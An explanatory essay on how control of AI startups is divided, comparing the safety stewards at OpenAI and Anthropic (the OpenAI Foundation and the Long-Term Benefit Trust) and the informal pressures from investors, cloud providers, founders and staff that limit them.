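# Safety stewards in control of AI startups

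## How control of a startup is divided, and what a safety steward is

A safety steward is a person or body that has legal power over an artificial intelligence company but no financial stake in it, and whose job is to protect the public from harm the company's products might cause. Two of the leading AI developers have one. A nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a trust run by people with no money in the company elects directors. The legal scholar Gad Weiss calls such bodies "Alignment Stewards" in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, and called them "Alignment Champions" in an earlier summary for the ECGI, a network of corporate governance scholars. They are unusual among startups, where founders and investors normally divide power between themselves.

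### Who runs an ordinary startup

Startups usually lose money for years before they make a profit, and they own little that a bank could seize, so banks rarely lend to them. Founders sell shares instead, mainly to venture capital firms, which pool money from investors such as pension funds and endowments and count on a few enormous successes to cover the losses from many failures. These firms invest in rounds, typically one to two years apart, and in each round the company issues new shares and negotiates new terms. Founders and employees hold common stock, while investors usually take preferred stock. This lets investors get their money back before common stockholders receive anything if the company is sold at a low price, and convert their shares into common stock to share in the gains if it does well.

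The chief executive runs the company from day to day. The board of directors, which sits above the chief executive, hires and fires top executives, sets their pay, approves large budget items, and decides whether to issue shares, sell the company, list it on a stock exchange or wind it up. According to *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025), the board answers to the stockholders, but in a venture-backed company a group of venture firms often holds most of the votes.

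Shareholders vote on a few fundamental matters, and on most of those they can vote only after the board puts the question to them. Investors who lack a majority of votes or seats usually bargain for vetoes, which lawyers call protective provisions, over a list of major steps such as a sale of the company. Ewens and Malenko (2025), in *Board Dynamics Over the Startup Life Cycle*, point out that a veto lets investors stop a transaction but not start one. They cite research on startup sales which found that, where venture firms did not control the board, common stockholders were more likely to receive some payment before the investors had recovered their full preference. Investors who wanted a sale but could not order it had to give up some of the proceeds to get the other directors' agreement.

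An invented company shows how the balance of control shifts. Its charter, the founding document that sets out shareholders' rights, fixes the board at five seats and reserves some for each side. Each share carries one vote. In every funding round, the company issues new shares only to investors, and these make up a quarter of all shares after the round.

| After round | Founders' seats | Investors' seats | Independent seats | Founders' share of votes | Who wins a dispute on the board |
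|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3 | 1 | 1 | 75% | The founders |
| Two | 2 | 2 | 1 | 56% | Whichever side the independent director joins |
| Three | 1 | 3 | 1 | 42% | The investors |

If the investors want to release a product in the spring and the founders want three more months of testing, the founders win the board vote after the first round even if everyone else opposes them. After the second round, one outsider decides. After the third, the investors win even if the outsider sides with the remaining founder. The founders still hold most of the shareholder votes after the second round, but they can't use them to delay the release, because the board sets the date and the charter keeps the founders from filling the investors' seats.

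Real boards follow roughly this path. Ewens and Malenko reconstructed the boards of 7,780 American startups that raised money between 2002 and 2017, using securities filings, a commercial database and extensive hand-sorting. At the first financing, founders and other executives controlled the board in 47% of firms. After the second, the median board had two executives, two investors and one independent director, and 36% of firms had shared control, meaning that neither executives nor investors held a majority. By the fourth financing, investors controlled 62% of boards. When founders lost their majority, control became shared in 71% of cases, and when shared control ended, investors took over in 85% of cases.

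This timetable can change. Among companies that raised their first money in 2003, investors controlled about 60% of boards after the second round, compared with about 25% for the 2013 cohort. Ewens and Malenko attribute much of the change to founders' greater bargaining power, since more private capital was competing to invest in startups over those years. Amazon also gave them something close to a natural experiment when it began renting out computing power in 2006. In sectors where startups no longer had to buy expensive hardware at the outset, founders needed less money, and investor control became less common relative to other sectors.

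That finding is relevant to AI companies because the developers of the largest models have followed the opposite trend, needing far more money and hardware than startups traditionally did. The figures themselves apply less well to AI companies, because the sample stops in 2017 and underrepresents California, where startups can often raise money within the state and avoid the filing the study relies on.

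### Formal control and informal influence

The seats, votes, vetoes and rights to appoint or dismiss directors described so far give formal control, but the people who hold them do not always get their way. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes "formal authority", the right to decide, from "real authority", effective control over decisions. It observes that shareholders have limited control over their board, that top executives may dominate the board, and that those executives often rubber-stamp proposals from their divisions.

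Their explanation is a small mathematical model. A principal has the right to choose a project, and an agent who works for her proposes one. Both spend effort finding out which projects are any good. The principal learns the answer with probability *E*, the agent with probability *e*. If she knows, she picks her own favourite, which is worth *B* to her. If she does not know and the agent does, she accepts his proposal, which on average is worth only α*B* to her. The number α, above zero and at most one, measures how far their interests agree. Her expected payoff is therefore

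*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B* − *g*(*E*)

where *g*(*E*) is what it costs her to stay informed. The agent's choice goes through with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. Put in some numbers: if the principal understands one proposal in five and the agent knows his business nine times in ten, the agent's preference prevails in 72% of cases, though the principal had the legal right to overrule every one of them.

Aghion and Tirole list conditions that shift real authority to subordinates, including a superior with too much to oversee, urgent decisions, and several superiors who must all agree before anyone can intervene. These conditions seem to fit a part-time outside board that has to judge a fast-moving engineering company.

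The model's assumption that α is above zero does not carry over so easily to stewards. It means that the agent's favourite project does the principal some good on average, so an ignorant principal does well to approve it. A steward, however, may face products that would do the public more harm than good. If the average proposal were harmful, a steward who could not tell good from bad would do better to refuse them all. The steward would then keep real authority, but would also block every good product.

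Knowledge is only one source of power without formal authority. Weiss is more concerned with dependence, the influence people acquire by supplying something the company cannot easily replace. Investors supply money, usually in instalments, and can attach demands to the next one. Large technology firms supply computing power as well as money. A celebrated founder brings in staff, customers and capital, and can threaten to leave. In the invented company after its first round, the founders hold three of the five board seats. If the company had cash for four months, the lone investor on the board could lose the vote on testing and then mention that there will be no more money without a spring release. The founders' majority would still be valid, but it might not decide the outcome. To work out who controls an AI startup, Weiss advises asking which participant is most indispensable to its survival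 and success, which can't be learned from the charter.

### What sets a steward apart

A steward changes how formal control is divided. If the invented company's charter had given an outside body with no claim on the profits the right to elect three of the five directors, founders and investors would be negotiating over only two seats. Later funding rounds would still dilute the founders' votes, but the steward would keep its board majority unless someone changed the charter. In Weiss's account, control is then no longer a zero-sum game between founders and investors, because a third party with different goals holds a large part of it.

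"No financial stake" means that the people who make the decisions don't stand to get richer by them. The institution itself may still have something to gain. OpenAI's nonprofit, for example, has had a claim on part of the company's profits, but under the structure OpenAI used until 2025, a majority of the nonprofit's directors held no shares in the company.

A steward is easily confused with the independent director in the table above, an outsider who already sits on startup boards to break ties. Founders and investors typically choose this director together, or all the shareholders vote, and the director stays only as long as they approve. Ewens and Malenko describe the director as a mediator, whose neutral casting vote each side accepts as protection against the other's opportunism. Consistent with this, they found that an independent director with a tie-breaking vote was 19% more likely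 to be on the board when the first round included a venture firm with a record of replacing chief executives. But founders and investors both want the company to become more valuable, and if they agree to release something dangerous, there is no tie for the director to break. Weiss adds that some scholars doubt whether these directors are independent of the investors, with whom they may hope to work again.

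A safety officer is an employee who may have a large staff and considerable influence over testing, but the chief executive can overrule or dismiss the officer, and the board can dismiss the chief executive. An advisory ethics panel is outside that chain of command, but it only makes recommendations, which management can ignore. Weiss classes safety committees, ethical guidelines and compliance systems as direct measures, close to daily operations. Stewardship is less direct because it changes who has the power to appoint the people who run those operations.

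A board committee falls somewhere between. Fan and Nguyen, who are critical of the structures at OpenAI and Anthropic, propose amending corporate law to require every AI startup to have a board-level AI safety committee. Directors on the committee would have more influence than a panel of advisers, and a legal mandate would apply even to companies whose founders don't want to share power. But the requirement alone doesn't settle who elects the directors. In the invented company after round three, the investors' majority could fill every seat on the committee.

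### How much power a steward can hold

Weiss describes a range of steward powers. At one end, the steward has complete control and can replace the leadership and set the company's course, as OpenAI's nonprofit can on paper. In the middle, it can block particular decisions, roughly as Anthropic's trust could in its early stage. At the other end, it only gives advice. An adviser with no vote or veto has no control rights, so it is barely a steward and differs little from an ethics panel.

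The middle of the range deserves more suspicion than it usually gets, because a steward's veto has the same limit as an investor's. It can stop a merger that is on the list of protected matters, but it cannot order another month of testing or dismiss a reckless chief executive. It also depends on the foresight of whoever wrote the list, and no contract covers every situation. For this reason, Ewens and Malenko treat the board majority as the control that counts when something unplanned comes up, which must happen fairly often in AI development. A steward who elects only a minority of directors also has partial power, since those directors hear what is going on and can argue about anything but can be outvoted.

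A startup does not have to create its own steward, as OpenAI and Anthropic did. Weiss suggests that professional stewards might emerge to serve several startups at once and spread the cost of their expertise, though this is speculation because no such market exists yet.

The company's legal form is a separate choice from the steward's powers, although the two are often paired. Three forms recur. A public benefit corporation (PBC) has directors who must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit and the interests of people affected by its conduct. A limited liability company (LLC) is a more flexible entity whose owners can agree to change or even remove the duties its managers owe. A purpose trust exists to advance a stated cause rather than to benefit particular people, as an ordinary trust does.

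### Two conditions for a steward to work

Weiss sets two requirements for any version of stewardship. The rights a steward holds on paper must give it the intended degree of control in practice. The steward must also make better decisions than the founders and investors it displaces, which Weiss defines as being less likely to cause social harm when safety and ethics are at stake. Weiss applies these tests in theory rather than judging the idea by the record of OpenAI and Anthropic, arguing that two companies are too few to separate the effects of the structure from everything else about them.

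Real control is a matter of degree. A nonprofit that can delay a release by a month has some control, even if it cannot cancel the release. Better judgement means better than that of whoever would otherwise have control. A steward who makes mistakes can still be an improvement on an investor who cares only about the next valuation, but it is much less clear that the same steward would be an improvement on a founder who worries about catastrophe and understands the technology far better.

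Meeting one requirement does not help a steward meet the other, and meeting only one can make matters worse. A wise steward without leverage does little good, but probably little harm. A steward with firm control and poor judgement could hold back valuable products or let dangerous ones through, and the people best placed to notice the mistake would have no vote to correct it.

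## The case for stewards, and the powers OpenAI and Anthropic gave them

OpenAI and Anthropic have given similar reasons for having a steward. They start by arguing that shareholders collect the profits from an AI product but can lose no more than the value of their shares, while a serious accident could do far more damage than that to other people.

### Why a company would hand control to outsiders

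A negative externality is harm that a business causes to outsiders and does not pay for. When Anthropic announced its trust in September 2023, it argued that AI might produce externalities of unprecedented size, from national security threats to economic disruption. It added that AI was advancing too fast for the laws and social norms that restrain other hazardous industries.

Suppose a company worth $100 billion is considering a release that would add $3 billion to its value but has a 1% chance of causing an accident that does $1 trillion of damage to other people. Lawsuits could take no more than the shareholders' stake in the company, so the accident's expected cost to them is 1% of $100 billion, or $1 billion. That leaves them with an expected gain of $2 billion. If customers gain another $2 billion from the product, society's expected benefit is $5 billion, against an expected harm of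 $10 billion. A director who looks after the shareholders should therefore approve the release, while one who looks after the public should refuse it, even if they agree on all of these estimates.

In many industries insurance narrows this gap, because insurers charge companies more for reckless behaviour. Anthropic told prospective shareholders in 2026 that it could not get cover for a catastrophic AI incident because the damages might be too large, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

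Investors can get their way without giving orders because they elect directors and can replace them, and companies often tie directors' pay to the share price. A director who turned down the release in the example would risk both her seat and her own money. Anthropic reasoned that new legal duties would not be enough to change this. As a public benefit corporation (PBC), it already required its directors to weigh the public good against returns, but shareholders still elected them. In a passage of the announcement that Weiss quotes, Anthropic said it wanted to give directors "the requisite accountability and incentives" to strike this balance properly. It therefore gave a separate body the right to elect some of the directors.

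OpenAI's founders had similar worries from the start. *Not for Private Gain* (Hedley, Gandhi, Calvin and colleagues, 2025) collects many of their statements. Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a 2015 email that if someone was going to build powerful AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Two years later he explained why OpenAI was a nonprofit: "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders."

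OpenAI's Charter, a public statement of its principles, says that the organisation's primary duty is to humanity. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. If another project that shares OpenAI's values and takes safety seriously comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI promises to stop competing with it and start helping it. A board elected by investors would have a strong reason to break that promise, since OpenAI would have to keep it just as their shares might be about to pay off.

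On the day Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to take as long as necessary over safety. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. But he could change his mind, or someone else could take his job. A steward who elects directors gives people outside management a way to hold the company to that pledge.

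Regulation could do some of this work by banning dangerous releases or making companies pay for the harm they cause, but a board can act faster. A legislature has to anticipate a danger, define it and give an agency power over it, while a board can look at last week's test results and postpone next week's release. Even Fried and Reiter (2026), whose paper *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* is largely a warning about stewards, accept that governments have limited ability to regulate such a fast-changing technology and that society might benefit from having what they call guardians inside AI firms.

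Fried and Reiter trace the decision to appoint guardians to three beliefs: that a firm should be run partly for society's benefit, that directors chosen by investors can't be trusted to do this, and that people who answer only to themselves can represent society. The $100 billion example supports the second belief, but gives much less support to the third. A steward without shares can refuse a dangerous release without losing money, but has no financial reward for judging it correctly. Fried and Reiter point out that a firm can't design incentives for benefiting society the way it can for making a profit, because benefiting society is too open-ended a goal.

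### The "Not for Private Gain" letters

The fullest public defence of a steward came when OpenAI proposed taking away most of its own steward's power. In December 2024 the company announced a plan to turn its for-profit arm into a PBC that would run the business. The nonprofit would receive shares and pursue charitable projects in fields like health care, education and science, but it would no longer control OpenAI.

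In April 2025 Hedley and colleagues asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities there, to stop the plan. The signatories included former OpenAI employees, the corporate law scholar Lucian Bebchuk, the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

Hedley and colleagues based their argument on OpenAI's founding documents. The nonprofit's legal purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Building AGI is one way to pursue that purpose, so the purpose takes priority if it conflicts with building AGI or building it first. OpenAI had defended its plan by saying that investors and skilled staff preferred companies with conventional shares. Hedley and colleagues replied that a charity with a duty to the public should expect that duty to put it at some competitive disadvantage, and that attracting money and talent served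 the purpose only indirectly.

They listed six safeguards in OpenAI's existing structure:

- The mission took priority over profit.
- OpenAI's leaders had a legal duty to advance the mission, which the attorneys general could enforce.
- Investors' profits had a cap, with everything above it going to the nonprofit.
- OpenAI had committed to a board with an independent majority.
- AGI would belong to the nonprofit once OpenAI built it.
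- The Charter committed OpenAI to stop competing with a safer project that was close to AGI.

According to the letter, the plan would end both the mission's priority and the enforceable duty, and AGI would by default belong to the new company. Press reports suggested that the plan would also remove the profit caps. OpenAI had not said whether it would keep the independent majority or the promise to help a safer rival.

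The PBC form did not reassure the signatories. Shareholders can sue if a PBC's directors strike the balance badly, but members of the public cannot. Shareholders also have a financial reason to complain about too much public benefit, but not about too little.

The signatories also did not think the nonprofit could sell its control for a fair price. They asked readers to imagine that a nonprofit devoted to the safe development of nuclear technology had controlled the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, and had sold that control in 1943 to fund other good causes. However well it spent the money, it would have given up its best chance of fulfilling its purpose. This argument is persuasive if the nonprofit can actually use its control. If it cannot, the price matters more than the signatories allow, because the nonprofit could at least put the money to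 use.

In the letter, Hedley and colleagues disputed the idea that humanity would be safer if OpenAI reached AGI first. They cited reports that the company had rushed safety tests to meet a release schedule and had broken a promise to give a fifth of its computing power to a safety team. But if those reports are right, the lapses happened while the nonprofit was in full control and all six safeguards were in place.

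The signatories partly conceded this, observing that the safeguards had not stopped management from trying to remove them. They asked the attorneys general for more than a return to the old structure. They wanted most directors to have no personal interest in the for-profit company, and they wanted any director who had undermined the integrity of the restructuring decision to leave the board. They also wanted the board to have its own staff and budget, prompt answers from management, and enough expertise to recognise conduct at odds with the mission. These requests concern what a steward needs to use power, while most of the six safeguards concern who has it.

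OpenAI revised its plan in May 2025 and agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. The campaigners sent a second letter that month, and in November, after the restructuring was complete, they published an update on how much control the nonprofit had kept.

### OpenAI's nonprofit under the capped-profit structure

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. By 2019 it had concluded that donations, which eventually came to about $130 million, would never pay for the computing power it wanted. It set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take money from investors and offer employees a share of the gains, up to a cap, while the nonprofit stayed in charge. Fried and Reiter stress that OpenAI had a steward because it began as a charity, whereas Anthropic chose to have one. Charity regulators made OpenAI's steward hard to remove.

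By August 2024 the subsidiary was a limited liability company named OpenAI Global, which the nonprofit controlled through intermediate companies. In effect, the nonprofit's board was the board of the business. It could hire and dismiss the chief executive, whom it briefly removed in 2023, and it had authority over products, partnerships and fundraising. It could also decide when OpenAI had reached AGI. This mattered commercially because Microsoft, the largest investor, had a licence to OpenAI's technology that excluded AGI.

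OpenAI's 2016 bylaws gave the sitting directors the exclusive right to appoint and remove board members and to set the board's size, although Weiss finds it unclear how long those provisions stayed in force. Investors had no vote. Microsoft could for a time send a non-voting observer to board meetings, but it reportedly gave up that place in 2024.

OpenAI also tried to keep directors' personal finances out of their decisions. Only a minority of directors could own a stake in the for-profit company at any one time, and those who did could not vote on matters where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, such as payouts. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that OpenAI's obligations under its Charter came first, even if this cost them some or all of their stake.

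Altman cited most of these arrangements when he testified to the US Senate in May 2023, and said they ensured OpenAI "remains focused on [its] long-term mission." On paper he had a good case, because the steward controlled the whole company, it owed its legal duty to humanity, and investors could not remove it. The nonprofit's power had few formal limits apart from its charitable purpose.

### OpenAI since October 2025

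OpenAI's restructuring, completed in October 2025, left the nonprofit in control but changed how it exercises that control. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, with its own board. Weiss notes that the Foundation appoints every member of that board. The Foundation can also remove them, according to the published terms on which Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, agreed not to object to the restructuring.

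Under the old structure, the nonprofit's directors could run the business themselves. Now the law gives that job to OpenAI Group's board, and if the Foundation dislikes a decision, it has to persuade the company's directors or replace them. This is still a great deal of power, because a steward that appoints the entire board does not have to win over directors chosen by founders or investors.

The Foundation can use one power without going through the company's board. Its Safety and Security Committee reviews how OpenAI develops and releases its models. Under the Delaware terms, the committee can require extra precautions or stop a release, even if the release meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's, though he can attend the company's board meetings as an observer and see the information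 its directors receive.

In the example of the $100 billion company, such a committee could refuse the release without dismissing anybody. That power is easier to use than the right to replace a board, which is so drastic that a steward might hesitate until it was too late. But the committee deals with safety and security, and many decisions that affect safety are not labelled as safety decisions. Raising another $50 billion, signing a long contract for computing power or promising customers a new model by summer may look like ordinary business, but any of these could make a later refusal much more expensive.

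The same problem affects the duties of OpenAI Group's directors. On questions of safety and security, the Delaware terms require them to consider only the mission, and on all other questions they balance interests as directors of any PBC do. Someone has to decide whether a question concerns safety and security, and that will usually be the directors themselves.

A more obvious weakness is that the two boards have nearly the same members. When the restructuring closed, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the board of OpenAI Group, including Altman. If the Foundation wanted to dismiss the company's directors for a reckless decision, most of its directors would be voting on their own conduct. The Delaware terms gave OpenAI a year to ensure that at least two Foundation directors, including the committee's chair, did not serve on the company's board. Two directors can put an objection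 on record, but the others can easily outvote them.

One advantage of overlap is that directors who attend both boards will know far more about the company than outsiders who meet a few times a year. That knowledge matters because, in Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior who knows little usually ends up approving what subordinates propose. But overlap conflicts with the original purpose of a steward, which was to get a second judgement from people who had not already committed themselves to the first.

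OpenAI said that all its shareholders now own ordinary stock that grows in value with the company, which suggests that the old profit caps are gone. However, "Not for Private Gain" noted in its November update that OpenAI had not disclosed the details.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Former OpenAI employees led by Dario Amodei founded Anthropic in 2021. They added a steward two years later, as part of a funding round that raised $450 million from investors including Spark Capital, Google and Salesforce. John Morley of Yale Law School, who helped design the arrangement, and two co-authors explained it in a 2023 post for Harvard Law School's corporate governance forum.

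Anthropic's steward is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a Delaware purpose trust outside the company. It shares the purpose stated in Anthropic's charter, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

The trustees must weigh shareholders' returns as well as the public's interest, as the directors of a PBC do, so they do not have to put the public first. A trustee who let Anthropic release a somewhat risky product because the company badly needed the revenue could plausibly claim to be doing the job correctly. OpenAI's nonprofit had a simpler instruction. Altman told the Senate that its main beneficiary was humanity, not investors.

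The trust is meant to have five members with experience of AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, none of whom has a financial interest in Anthropic. The company picked the first group. Since then the sitting trustees have elected their successors for one-year terms. Only the trustees vote on whether a colleague stays, so the trust resembles the self-selecting board of OpenAI's nonprofit. Unlike that board, the trust is subject to a "failsafe" provision, which lets a large supermajority of Anthropic's shareholders change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent.

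Anthropic's first choices for the trust included Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on making AI systems do what people intend, who left in 2024. Neil "Buddy" Shah, a global health executive, chairs the trust, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Later appointees include Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court; and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, whose appointment Anthropic announced on its website. The blogger thezvi concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Judging by the names alone, that seems fair. People with these backgrounds may be good at resisting pressure and spotting evasive answers, but they will depend on others to tell them whether a model is dangerous.

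The trust gets its power from Class T shares, which have almost no financial value but let it elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. The number of directors it could elect was small at first and grew, so that the trust would eventually choose a majority of the board. This gave the founders and early investors several years of ordinary control before the steward took over.

Class T also has what Anthropic calls protective provisions, which its announcement described as a right to receive notice of actions that could significantly alter the company or its business. Investors usually use "protective provisions" to mean vetoes. Notice helps the trustees, who are outside the company, object to a merger they might otherwise not hear about, but it does not by itself let them stop one.

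By October 2026 the trust had the right to elect a majority of Anthropic's board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) examined the company's charter and found that the board had seven seats. Common shareholders elected two directors, Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president. Investors with preferred stock elected one, Yasmin Razavi. The trust could elect the other four and had filled three of those seats, with Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis.

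The empty seat left six directors in office, so the trust's three could tie with the other three. The charter gave the casting vote to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, so he would have decided the outcome of a dispute between management and the trust's directors. The trust could have prevented this by filling the seat, so the founders had not taken its majority away. But a steward with a one-seat majority loses it whenever one of its directors resigns or falls ill, and finding a replacement may be hard.

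An earlier version of the charter limited the trust differently. According to loops, certain matters, listed in a private agreement, needed the approval of either 61% of the directors or the director elected by the investors. On a board of seven, 61% means five votes, so four trust directors could not have passed such a measure alone. By October 2026 the charter no longer contained this rule, although loops suspects that a separate unpublished agreement still gave the investors' director some special powers.

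### What changed when Anthropic went public

Anthropic's founders gained a much stronger position when the company sold shares to the public. Anthropic filed its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October and listed on Nasdaq on 19 November. It now has five classes of common stock, most of which exist to separate voting rights from financial stakes.

The public buys Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Large business partners hold Class N shares, which have financial value but generally no vote. According to thezvi, these partners include Google and Amazon, whose stakes were each worth more than $100 billion at the offer price. Employees other than the founders hold Class E shares, which carry votes on a few matters but have no financial value. The trust holds the single Class T share. The single Class F share belongs to a company whose members are the seven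 co-founders, and it carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters put to shareholders.

The founders decide by majority how to use that 50.1%, so any four of them can outvote every other shareholder. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), the trust elects four of the seven directors, which leaves three for the shareholder vote that the founders control. Before the listing, investors had the right to elect their own director.

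In a draft prospectus, Anthropic described its founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. They may well be, but they also have a financial stake in the company. Share counts in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* show that each founder has more than 240 million Class A shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price of $83. They have pledged to give 80% of their equity to charity, which reduces their financial motive but doesn't remove it.

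The trust can still control the board through the majority it elects, if those directors vote together. Suppose the trustees believe that Anthropic is about to release a dangerous model. They cannot order a delay or, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, dismiss Dario Amodei directly. Their share lets them elect directors but generally gives them no vote on other shareholder matters. They have to convince the four directors they elected, or replace any who disagree, and those four must then outvote the other three. If one of the four sides with management and the trustees do not replace that director in time, the release goes ahead.

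Some decisions need both sides' agreement. A merger, for example, normally needs the approval of both the board and the shareholders, so the trust's directors could refuse to put a sale to a vote, and the founders could vote down a sale that those directors wanted. But shareholders have no right to vote on most decisions about AI models, so the founders' votes are of little use against the board on those decisions.

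thezvi nevertheless expects the founders to run Anthropic indefinitely, and says that together with the employees they can overrule the trust. On board seats alone this would be too strong, since four votes beat three. It becomes more plausible if the founders can threaten to override trustees who oppose them, because the trustees would then have a reason to give way before anyone took a vote.

Anthropic's board has set up a safety and risk committee, whose members are Narasimhan and Liddell, both elected by the trust. Unlike OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, it belongs to the company's board and not to the steward. Because the trust controls the board, Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and does not need an independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, a founder, on its nominating committee, which gives her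 more say in choosing directors.

The founders will lose their special share if the number of them in their joint company stays below three for 90 days in a row. A 450-day transition then begins, after which Anthropic cancels the Class F and Class E shares without payment. The trust would then face only ordinary shareholders. According to The Standard, the board will at that point split into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, which makes it harder for a hostile buyer to replace all the directors at once. This could be a long way off, because the founders are fairly young and have worked together for years.

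The agreement that governs the trust is the most important document for judging it. When loops examined the structure in October 2026, shortly before the prospectus appeared, that agreement was not public, and the trust had no duty to publish reports about itself. OpenAI's arrangement is easier to check because the public officials who negotiated it published their terms.

| | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
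|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Nonprofit | Purpose trust |
| Who chooses its members | Sitting directors | Sitting trustees, for one-year terms; Anthropic chose the first group |
| Whom they must serve | Humanity, through the charitable mission | A balance of shareholders, people affected and the public purpose |
| Company directors it elects | All | Four of seven; the founders' votes decide the other three |
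| Power to stop a release | Yes, through its Safety and Security Committee | Only through the directors it elects |
| Power to dismiss the chief executive | Through the company's directors | Through the company's directors, if its four agree |
| Overlap with the company's board | All Foundation directors but one in October 2025 | Trustees are separate from the directors they elect |
| Whether shareholders can override it | No | Yes, by a large supermajority |
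| Main gap in the public record | Details of any remaining profit caps | The trust agreement, unpublished in early October 2026 |

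## The case that informal influence limits what stewards can prevent

The stewards of OpenAI and Anthropic can elect directors, but they can't supply the money, computers and skilled people that the companies need. Investors, technology firms, founders and staff provide these, and any of them can threaten to stop. Weiss argues that such threats can sway even a steward who has full legal control and cares only about the public.

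### Money that arrives in instalments

According to Weiss, staged financing (funding a startup one round at a time) is one of venture firms' strongest means of control, especially in the startup's early years. The firms' leverage grows as the startup's cash runs down.

If an existing investor refuses to fund the next round, the startup can look for money elsewhere, but the refusal will put other investors off. The existing investor has often sat on the board, watched the product take shape and seen accounts that outsiders haven't, so outsiders assume it has a good reason for refusing. Suppose that half of all startups looking for money are sound, and that existing investors keep funding nine in ten of the sound ones but only three in ten of the weak ones. An outsider who knows only that the existing investor has refused should then give the startup a one in eight chance of being sound.

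When an investor stops backing a steward's startup, outsiders can't easily tell why. If the investor left because the steward insisted on three more months of testing, the startup may look much like one whose product doesn't work. The steward can explain what happened, but outsiders may doubt the explanation because every startup that loses its backer offers one.

### Computing power and data

Startups building large general-purpose models need huge amounts of computing power and training data, and large technology firms can provide both. A substantial part of Microsoft's multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI is thought to have been credit for using Microsoft's data centres, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off access to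 its servers.

A startup that loses a venture investor needs to find someone else with money, but if it loses its data centres, it needs replacement machines quickly, and only a few firms have enough to spare.

These firms may also want things that an ordinary investor doesn't. Weiss mentions early access to a startup's technology and higher sales of cloud computing. A cloud provider could therefore object to delaying a new model even if the delay would hardly affect the startup's long-term profits, because customers wouldn't be paying to run the model on the provider's servers in the meantime.

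### A founder who might leave

Venture firms often back an early-stage startup mainly for its team, so if the founder leaves, they may feel they own a stake in what Weiss calls an "empty shell". He thinks a valued founder who threatens to leave over safety policy could endanger the company as much as an investor who threatens to stop funding it.

Informal influence makes the right to dismiss a chief executive hardest to use against the person stewards most need to control. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and took him back five days later. But founders can also use their influence to support stewards. A celebrated founder who refused to stay unless the company tested its models properly might do more for safety than any provision in its charter.

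### Staff who own shares

Staff have similar power over a company if enough of them are willing to leave together. Startups rarely have the cash to match the salaries skilled engineers could earn elsewhere, so they pay partly in shares, which can become extremely valuable. In February 2024 OpenAI completed a deal that let employees sell shares to the venture firm Thrive Capital at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier.

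An employee who receives only a salary has good reason to be cautious, since she could lose her job if a gamble fails and would earn little if it succeeds. Shares give her part of the gains. A skilled AI developer also has less to fear from failure, because other companies would be eager to hire her. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calls employees and suppliers "superstakeholders" if they have a large stake in future profits and the company can't do without their contribution. They are as willing to take risks as shareholders and have far more power to hurt the company. On this account, Microsoft was also a superstakeholder, because it owned a stake in OpenAI and supplied its computing power.

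The chapter takes its title from a theory by the economists Oliver Hart, who later signed the "Not for Private Gain" letter, and Luigi Zingales. They use "amoral drift" for the tendency of public companies to abandon social commitments under market pressure. In their theory, a bidder offers to buy a company for more than its market price, planning to raise profits by running it in a more harmful way. Suppose a shareholder would gain $500 by selling and would pay $10,000 to prevent the harm. If her decision has only a one-in-a-million chance of determining whether the bid succeeds, the harm counts for about a cent in her calculation, so she sells, and thousands of others sell for the same reason. Directors who want to keep their jobs anticipate this and adopt the more profitable policy before any bidder appears.

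Hart and Zingales propose several defences that take power away from ordinary shareholders, including protective charter provisions, shares with unequal votes, and boards like those of charitable foundations. According to the chapter, OpenAI and Anthropic adopted similar defences but guarded against the wrong people. Their staff and suppliers, who had also become shareholders, could put pressure on the board without winning a vote.

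I find this argument more persuasive about the power of staff than about their motives. Staff with no shares could still halt a company by leaving, and staff who own shares may have other reasons for siding with management. The chapter's account of what happened at OpenAI in 2023 is explicitly speculative. One commenter on *Determining the power of investors over Frontier AI Labs is strategically important*, a 2024 forum post, thought that talent and fascination with the technology might be even more powerful than capital. Staff worried about safety could also threaten to leave if management were reckless.

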